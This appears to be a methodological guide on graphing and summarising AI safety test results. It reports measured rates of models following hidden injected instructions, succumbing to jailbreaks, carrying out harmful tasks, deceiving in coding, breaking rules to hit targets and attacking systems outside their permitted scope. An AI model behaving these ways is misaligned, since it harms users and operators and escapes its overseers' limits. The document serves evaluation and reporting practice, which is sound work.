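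A correlation matrix is a heatmap of the agreement between every pair of tests. Its colour scale should run from −1 to 1, with a neutral colour at zero, so that weak agreement doesn't look strong. Each cell should show its coefficient, and the caption should give the number of models. Dementaviciute and colleagues put the standard error of a rank correlation across fifteen models at about 0.27 when the true value is near zero, so a dark cell can easily be noise. The diagonal, which would otherwise contain only 1s, is a good place for each test's reliability.

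The same layout can show how often two models give different answers. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) uses it for models on two reasoning benchmarks, with black borders around pairs that have similar accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, one of the two benchmarks, these pairs gave different answers on 16% to 66% of the questions. A bar chart of accuracy would show only that the models in each pair have similar scores.

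A graph can show whether a conclusion depends on the analysis by including a row for each defensible choice of judge, scoring rule and exclusions. In an example from education, Yang and Wang had eight language models mark the essays from a trial of a literacy programme, then recalculated the programme's effect with each set of marks. The effect was 0.44 with the original human marks and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with the models' marks. Their graph has a row for each marker, with a 95% interval, and a dashed line at the original estimate. It shows that the estimated effect is positive with every marker, but its size depends heavily on who marks the essays.

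The number of rows grows quickly in safety tests, where three judges, two ways of treating refusals and two ways of treating unreadable answers produce twelve rows. A small grid beside the plot can show which choices produced each row, and a distinct marker should identify the analysis the testers chose in advance. Readers should not judge a result by how many rows support it, because all twelve use the same responses and testers can add rows by listing minor variants.

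Plotting every analysis choice is useful because experts may not agree on the best one. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* found wide variation across 1,253 statistical models that researchers had applied to the same question and data, and greater expertise did not reduce it. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* adds that researchers who try many analyses and report the most pleasing one can substantially overstate an effect.

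### Conventions for every graph

| Convention | How to apply it |
|---|---|
| One direction of "safer" | Convert defender success to attack success before drawing, and label the safer end of the axis |
| Intervals labelled by type | Write "95% Wilson interval" or "95% prediction interval" in the caption, never just "error bars" |
| Sample sizes printed | Put "3 of 50" beside the row |
| Missing distinguished from zero | Draw a zero as a marker with its interval; for a missing result, leave out the marker and print the reason |
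| Floors and ceilings marked | Add a note such as "10 of 12 models at 0%" |
| Independent tests distinguished from the developer's own | Use filled markers for outside testers and hollow ones for developers |
| Different estimands in separate panels | Give each panel its own title and axis label |
| No line between versions tested differently | Break the line and mark the date on which the test changed |
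| Date and set-up stated | Name the test software, the level of reasoning effort and the date of the figures |

Printing the sample size does not replace an interval. *Statistical fallacies in orthopedic research* points out that a graph shows a percentage from 2 cases the same way as one from 100, and that printing the number of cases does not change the visual impression.

Under these conventions, a graph of the conflicting tests of GPT-6 Astra and Sol would show OpenAI's results as hollow markers in one panel and AISI's as filled markers in another. Readers could then see at a glance that the order of the models reverses between the panels and that the developer ran only one of the tests.

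Two charts in OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 had bars that didn't match their printed values. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) points out that in one chart, the bars for 69.1% and 30.8% were the same height, and the bar for 52.8% was taller than both. In the other, on deception, the bar for 50.0% was shorter than the one for 47.4%. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* identifies the 50% as GPT-5's rate of deception in coding and the 47.4% as that of the older o3, so the chart made GPT-5 look less deceptive than o3 even though its printed rate was higher. OpenAI later corrected the charts in its blog post. Using software to draw the marks and labels from one table, then checking that the marks and printed values are in the same order, can help prevent such errors.

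The launch of GPT-6 Astra a year later had a different problem, because OpenAI changed the reported scores after publishing them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% by the next day, while Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's, then about a fifth, then a third again. On a mathematics test, Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, while Claude Fable 5.1's reported score went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Astra's lead grew from about 10 points to 20, then shrank to 15.

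OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the snapshot, set-up and run. That is a good reason to draw intervals. But two Stanford researchers pointed out to her that the system card does not give the number of items in the hallucination test, so readers can't calculate intervals themselves. The set-up made a much larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning, where Astra scored 99.9% with an especially powerful set of tools and 63% with the benchmark's standard set. A graph should show these scores as two labelled markers.

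### Four models redrawn

The table in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* covers twelve models and four tests. Four of the models are enough to show most of the difficulties: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each test measures something different, so each has its own panel. All four panels share an axis from 0% to 100% and list the models alphabetically. In the plain-text version below, "o" marks the estimate, dashes show the 95% Wilson interval, and the numbers on the right are percentages.

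```
Unsafe outcomes, % of cases (further left is safer)
                  0         25        50        75        100
AGENTHARM: harmful tasks carried out (n = 50)
Claude Opus 4.6    -o----                                    6 (2-16)
GPT-5.4           --o---                                     4 (1-13) *
Grok 4.20                                 ------o----        74 (60-84)
Llama 4 Maverick  not completed (API rate limits)

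INJECAGENT: hidden instructions followed (n = 50)
Claude Opus 4.6   o---                                       0 (0-7)
GPT-5.4           o---                                       0 (0-7)
Grok 4.20         -o---                                      2 (0-10)
Llama 4 Maverick              -----o-----                    42 (29-56)

ODCV-BENCH: rules broken to meet a target (n = 78 to 80)
Claude Opus 4.6     ---o---                                  12 (6-20)
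GPT-5.4                 ----o----                            24 (16-34)
Grok 4.20                               -----o---            67 (56-76)
Llama 4 Maverick      --o----                                16 (10-26)

AGENTDOJO: direction of scale unconfirmed (n = 250 or fewer)
Claude Opus 4.6                                          -o  100 (98-100)
GPT-5.4                                                  -o  100 (98-100)
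Grok 4.20                       --o--                        40 (34-46)
Llama 4 Maverick                                     --o-    92 (88-94)

* GPT-5.4 was also the judge on this test.
```

GPT-5.4 judged every model on AgentHarm, including itself, so the asterisk marks its own score as possibly biased. Llama 4 has no marker in that panel because a marker at zero would look like a perfect result. The zeros on InjecAgent have markers, with intervals that reach 7%. In the full figure, that panel would carry the note "10 of 12 models at 0%". All the markers would be filled because none of the results comes from a model's developer.

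The AgentDojo panel comes last because it has two problems. Its scores may run in the opposite direction, in which case Opus and GPT-5.4 resisted every attack. The sample size is also doubtful. Li and colleagues give it as 250, from 50 attacks in each of five simulated workspaces, but only five of the twelve models completed the fifth. If Grok completed only four, its interval should run from 33% to 47% instead of 34% to 46%. The difference is small, but the label should still be correct.

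A bar chart of averages would reduce all this to four bars, and their heights would depend on choices that the chart does not show:

| | Average of available scores | Missing score counted as zero | AgentDojo reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.5% | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.0% | 32.0% | 7.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 45.8% | 45.8% | 50.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.0% | 37.5% | 22.0% |

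Llama 4 ranks last if the average leaves out its missing score, but third if software treats the empty cell as zero. Reversing the AgentDojo score lowers the average for Opus from 29.5% to 4.5%, and neither average matches any of its four results, which are 0%, 6%, 12% and 100%.

A radar chart, which puts each test on a spoke and joins the scores into a shape, keeps the separate results but adds a distortion of its own. With four spokes and scores $r_1$ to $r_4$, the area of the shape is

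$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_1r_2+r_2r_3+r_3r_4+r_4r_1),$$

which depends on which tests are neighbours. With the spokes in the order AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, the area is 0.025 for GPT-5.4 and 0.034 for Opus, so GPT-5.4 looks safer. Swapping AgentDojo and InjecAgent changes the areas to 0.125 and 0.064, and Opus looks safer. The order of the spokes is arbitrary, so a reader who compares the sizes of the shapes may be comparing nothing more than a layout decision. Dots on aligned scales avoid this because reordering the panels does not move any dot.

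People who use screen readers need a version in words, which also helps anyone who wants to check how they have read the graph:

> The graph shows unsafe outcomes for four models on four tests. Grok 4.20 has the highest rate on AgentHarm (74%) and ODCV-Bench (67%). Llama 4 Maverick has the highest rate on InjecAgent (42%, against 2% or less for the others) and no result on AgentHarm. On AgentDojo, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 score 100%, Llama 4 Maverick scores 92% and Grok 4.20 scores 40%, but it is not confirmed that a high score on this test is bad. The graph includes no average because the tests measure different things.

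### The case for a leaderboard

A graph that shows disagreement between results takes more effort to read than a ranked list, and there is a reasonable case for the list. A buyer with five minutes can use it. It also applies one rule to every model, whereas a figure with many panels lets each company cite the panel that favors its model. If testers don't publish a ranking, somebody else will probably make a less careful one from their numbers.

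These are good arguments for ranking models on a single test, where every position is based on the same quantity. They are weaker for a ranking across tests, which needs a composite score and a choice of weights. Even on one test, a list of positions suggests more precision than the data provide. On AgentHarm, GPT-5.4 ties for first place with 2 unsafe results in 50, and Qwen 3.5 35B is ninth of eleven with 8 in 50. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.09 for this difference, so chance could explain it. Comparing the two models task by task might separate them better, but a leaderboard does not include the data needed to do so.

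Giving each model a range of ranks works better than grouping models into tiers, because the first model may be indistinguishable from the second, and the second from the third, while the first and third clearly differ. To find the ranges, testers draw the test's items at random, with replacement, to make a new test of the same length, rank the models on it, and repeat this a few thousand times. A leaderboard can then list each model with its score and the range that contains 95% of its ranks, such as "1st to 7th". This is nearly as quick to read as tiers, and it shows a buyer which of the shortlisted models could not be distinguished by the test.

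## Writing the summary

A decision-maker may read one paragraph of a safety report and nothing else. For the conflicting tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, that paragraph could consist of the sentences in the right-hand column:

| Part | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Claim | The published tests do not show that Astra keeps to its permitted targets more reliably than Sol. |
| Conditions | Both tests used hacking exercises in which a model could attack something it had no permission to touch. |
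| Range | Across the two tests, the rate of such attacks ran from 0% to 29% for Astra and from 6% to 48% for Sol. |
| Strongest contrary result | In OpenAI's own test, Astra never overstepped and Sol did so 48% of the time. |
| Likely reason | AISI's test reversed the order, perhaps because it counted a longer form of attack and because Astra sometimes took an automated reply as permission. |
| Not tested | Neither test shows what the models do when they cannot tell that they are being tested. |

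The claim comes first because some readers will stop there. The claim is modest, but it matters to a security team that planned to switch to Astra because it seemed better at staying in scope. The contrary result should be the one a well-informed critic would raise, even if another is easier to explain away. The reason should be stated with a "perhaps" until somebody reruns one of the tests with the suspected cause removed.

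### What "mixed results" can mean

"Results were mixed" can mean that the tests gave conflicting results, that they were designed to answer different questions, or that there is too little evidence to tell. In the first case the reader needs to look for the cause, in the second to choose the question that matters, and in the third to do more testing. A small test that found no failures needs its own wording, because readers easily mistake that result for proof of safety.

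| Finding | When it applies | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| The tests disagree | The estimand is the same and chance is an unlikely explanation | "Two tests of the same behaviour found failure rates of 5% and 20%, on 400 requests each. The testers compared the judges, settings and model versions and found no cause. Until somebody finds one, plan for 20%." |
| The tests ask different questions | The estimands differ | "Attackers succeeded on 5% of goals with one attempt and on 40% within 100 attempts. The 5% describes casual misuse, and the 40% describes a persistent attacker." |
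| The evidence is too thin | The interval includes both no difference and a difference that would matter | "The old version failed on 6 of 20 requests and the new one on 3 of 20. Twenty requests each are too few to tell whether the update helped." |
| There were no failures | The observed count is zero | "The model refused all 50 fraud requests. For requests of this kind, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7%." |

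"Plan for 20%" is a judgement that suits a reader who would be harmed more by underestimating the failure rate than by overestimating it.

Experiments on readers support putting numbers in such sentences. In 2014, Budescu and colleagues reported that people in many countries read phrases such as "very likely" as less extreme than the UN's climate panel intended, and that printing the numerical range next to the phrase brought their interpretations closer to the intended meaning. In 2020, Van der Bles and colleagues found that a numerical range lowered readers' trust in a figure only slightly, while a vague verbal warning lowered it more. Neither study used AI test results, so a draft summary, like a draft graph, needs testing on a few intended readers.

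### A weak summary and a sound one

Suppose a company wants to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 would be the safer choice for an AI agent, and all it has are the four benchmark results that Li and colleagues published for each. A weak summary might read:

> Claude Opus 4.6 is the safer model, averaging 29.5% unsafe outcomes on four benchmarks against 32.0% for GPT-5.4. It breaks rules half as often, and both models are immune to prompt injection.

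The arithmetic is right, but the company would come away misinformed. A sound summary of the same results is longer:

> The evidence slightly favours Claude Opus 4.6 over GPT-5.4 for keeping to rules under pressure, but does not settle how well either resists hidden instructions. On ODCV-Bench, Opus broke rules to meet a target in 12% of about 80 scenarios and GPT-5.4 did so in 24%, but the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to 24 points. AgentHarm showed no clear difference, with Opus carrying out 3 of 50 harmful tasks and GPT-5.4 carrying out 2, as judged by GPT-5.4. Both resisted all 50 hidden instructions on InjecAgent, but the true attack success rate could still be up to 7%. Nobody has confirmed whether a higher published score on AgentDojo is better or worse, so we can't tell whether both models resisted nearly every attack or gave in to nearly every one. The benchmarks measure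 different behaviours, so this summary gives no overall score. None of the benchmarks used this company's tools and safeguards.

Each change has a reason:

| Weak summary | Sound summary | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The safer model" | "Slightly favours", for one behaviour | Only one of the four tests gives any sign of a difference |
| Averages of 29.5% and 32.0% | No overall score | The averages depend on the unconfirmed direction of the AgentDojo scale |
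| "Half as often" | Both rates, with the range for the gap | The ratio sounds settled, but the gap could be close to zero |
| "Immune" | 0 of 50, with an upper limit of 7% | Fifty attacks cannot rule out a low success rate |
| AgentHarm appears only in the average | Both counts, and the name of the judge | This is the only result that favours GPT-5.4, even though chance could explain it |
| AgentDojo appears only in the average | Both possible readings | If the scores run as published, "immune" is badly wrong |
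| No limits stated | The company's own set-up remains untested | The company is deciding about its own product |

If the summary has room for only one sentence, it should be the opening one, because that sentence includes the open question about hidden instructions. A mistake on that question could do the most harm, since an agent that reads email or web pages constantly processes text from strangers.

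### When two developers tested each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and published the results on the same day in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, which used simulated settings to cover behaviours such as sycophancy, self-preservation and helping with misuse. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and reported their results next to those of four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards, so the results do not describe the products as customers used them.

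One of OpenAI's tests checks whether a user can persuade a model to ignore its system-level instructions. Human red-teamers had found the test conversations by working on particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed them to Claude word for word. Claude did better than OpenAI's o3, but it had an advantage because nobody had searched for its weak points. OpenAI says the result is expected for this reason.

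Other results depended on scoring. Claude refused up to 70% of the questions in the hallucination tests, while o3 and o4-mini refused fewer and made up more answers. Which behavior is better depends on whether a wrong answer is worse for the user than no answer. On jailbreaks, Claude did worse than o3 and o4-mini overall, but in one scenario it matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for the automatic grader's errors. On a test of guarding a password, o3 and both Claude models had perfect scores, so the test did not distinguish them.

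OpenAI disclosed these problems well. In its introduction, it states that the comparison is not like for like, since it knows its own models better and has different access to them, and it warns against sweeping claims. It repeats the caution beside the test with the replayed conversations, so readers who skip the introduction will still see it. Readers could learn how each model did on each test, and that Claude's high refusal rate deserved attention, but not which company's models were safer.

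Press coverage left out some of this detail. VentureBeat reported that both companies found that reasoning models, including o3, o4-mini and Claude 4, resisted jailbreaks, unlike general chat models such as GPT-4.1. That may describe the broad pattern fairly, but someone choosing between Claude and o3 also needed to know that Claude did less well in OpenAI's tests.

### Joint tests by government institutes

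Government institutes have tried to remove such differences by agreeing on methods beforehand. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes their international network's third joint exercise, which tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led the exercise. Three members ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

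According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the aim was to align the participants' approaches. Mismatched results from the institutes' 2024 mathematics exercise had shown the need for this.

Graders can use the same method and still reach different verdicts. In a follow-up on data leaks, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) note that automated and human grading may be inconsistent because opinions differ about a task and its context. For example, if an agent puts a customer's phone number in an email to a colleague, one grader may see a leak and another may see ordinary office work. In this case the definition of a leak needs to be clearer, since more test cases would only produce more disputed verdicts.

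The two institutes also recall from the joint exercise that agents can have trouble handling sensitive data properly even when nobody is attacking them, which is a useful warning for a company about to deploy one. But the exercise was designed to improve testing, so a summary should present its findings as evidence about methods and common kinds of failure, not as a ranking of models.

### A press comparison of red-team figures

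In another article, VentureBeat set Claude Opus 4.5 beside several OpenAI models in a large table. The row for attack success on one attempt at coding tasks contains 4.7%, 89% and 5%, and reading across it suggests that GPT-5 is far weaker than the other two models. The text of the article gives these figures quite different origins:

| Model | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | One attempt by attack software from Gray Swan that learns from its failures |
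| GPT-5 | 89% | Tests by outside firms before OpenAI patched the model; the rate fell below 1% within two weeks |
| o1 | 5% | Requests for malicious code, one attempt each |

The article also gives 4.7% as Opus 4.5's score on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, so it is unclear whether the figure is for coding tasks or the whole benchmark. It reports a roughly sevenfold improvement in coding over Sonnet 4.5, whose attack success rate it gives as 70%. Dividing 70% by its three rates for Opus 4.5 (4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%) gives 15, 2.1 and 1.1, none of which is close to seven.

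Below the table, VentureBeat discloses the main problem, which is that the attack surfaces, attempt counts and success criteria differ. It also gives buyers the sound advice to ask which test matches the threats they face. But a reader who copies the table into a slide will leave this text out. Separate rows for the three measures, with the tester and attempt budget in each label, would have kept the caution with the numbers.

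The article does support a narrower comparison. On the one benchmark used to test models from several developers, Opus 4.5 had a lower attack success rate (4.7%) than Gemini 3 Pro (12.5%) and GPT-5.1 (21.9%). The article does not show how Opus 4.5 compares with GPT-5 or o1.

### Results that never reach the summary

VentureBeat's table has "Not published" where a developer gave no figure. Several of these entries are for repeated attacks on OpenAI's models. The developer may never have run the test, or may have withheld a result it disliked, and outsiders usually cannot tell which.

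Selective reporting can mislead even when every published number is correct. Suppose an update changes nothing, and the developer compares the old and new versions on twelve independent tests. By chance, the new version will look better on about six of them. A summary that covered only those six would show improvement on every test it mentioned. Readers could discount that result if they knew there were twelve tests, so a summary should state how many tests the testers ran, how many it mentions, and where to find the others.

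Deciding early what to test and report also helps. The same network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, treats preregistration as best practice in its guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). Evaluators agree on the experiments, and even on a draft of the results report, before they start work on the model. The guidance also calls for them to record the settings they tried and discarded. Red teams cannot plan every attack, but they can promise in advance to report how long they worked, which approaches failed and which succeeded.

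### What current guidance asks for

The most detailed official guidance, NIST AI 800-2, is still provisional. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as a voluntary set of practices for automated benchmarks, published as a first draft in January 2026 and open for comment until 31 March. Under the draft, evaluators should report confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims to avoid overgeneralising, according to ExecutiveGov. The international network's July 2026 guidance still linked to this draft rather than a final version.

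NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a newer draft, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the help that a model gives people beyond what they already know. "SI" stands for super intelligence. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the term is also in the new name of the NIST centre responsible, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

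To make results comparable, the network says evaluators should mark every model's answers with the same criteria, rubric and grader. Prompts and settings may differ between models if the aim is to find out the most that each can do. The network also asks for uncertainty ranges, full logs from both the model and the judge, and an investigation when a result differs substantially from the developer's own. But red-teaming and the interpretation of results are outside the guidance's scope, so it offers little help to someone who has to reconcile a benchmark with a red team's findings.

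The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The network notes that an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result does not come from a fault in the test), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility (others can obtain the result again). External validity is the most relevant of the three to a summary, because the summary is where testers are most tempted to present a test result as if it described the model in use.

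STREAM, a reporting standard proposed in 2025, is narrower, covering only what developers' model reports should disclose about chemical and biological tests. It comes with a three-page template. Many of the disclosures it covers, such as how the testers graded the answers and how the results influenced decisions, would be just as useful in a report on fraud or hacking.

### Too much to read, or too much to reveal

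Some developers and buyers will object that this much disclosure defeats its purpose. VentureBeat puts the Opus 4.5 system card at 153 pages, and few buyers will read that many. Detailed results can also help attackers by showing them which jailbreaks worked. If test questions are published, developers may train later models on them. FedScoop reports that Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, withheld the questions in its DualChem chemistry benchmark for this reason.

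A layered report meets most of these concerns. The top layer is the summary paragraph. Below it comes a page or two with every result, its count and its interval, and below that the results records and the logs. Attack prompts and unpublished questions go into a restricted layer that only the developer and selected outside reviewers can open. The public layers can still describe a weakness without explaining how to exploit it:

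> Testers found one method that gets the model to help with fraud. Finding it took them six hours, and it worked on 9 of 10 further requests. The developer and a government institute have the details.

Layering a report can also hide bad news. Most readers will miss a failure that appears only on page 120, so the strongest contrary result has to stay in the top layer. Testers could also use the restricted layer to withhold results that are embarrassing rather than dangerous. They should publish a list of what they withheld and why, and ask a reviewer with full access to confirm that the summary matches the evidence.

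Small testing organisations may not have the resources to do all of this, and the network does not say which practices they should prioritise. The easiest are reporting the counts, naming the judge and the model version, and including a sentence on what nobody tested, since these require no new experiments.

### A reviewer's checklist

1. Does the summary name the model version, the test and the tester?
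2. Can you find a count and an interval for every percentage?
3. Do figures that appear side by side share an estimand, a judge and an attempt budget? If not, do their labels make this clear?
4. Where the summary reports "no difference" or "no failures", how large a difference or failure rate could the test have missed?
5. If there is an average or a composite score, can you see its parts and weights?
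6. Is the strongest contrary result in the summary itself?
7. Did anybody test the explanation for a disagreement, or is it a guess?
8. How many tests did the testers run, and where are the results that the summary omits?
9. What does your decision depend on that nobody tested?
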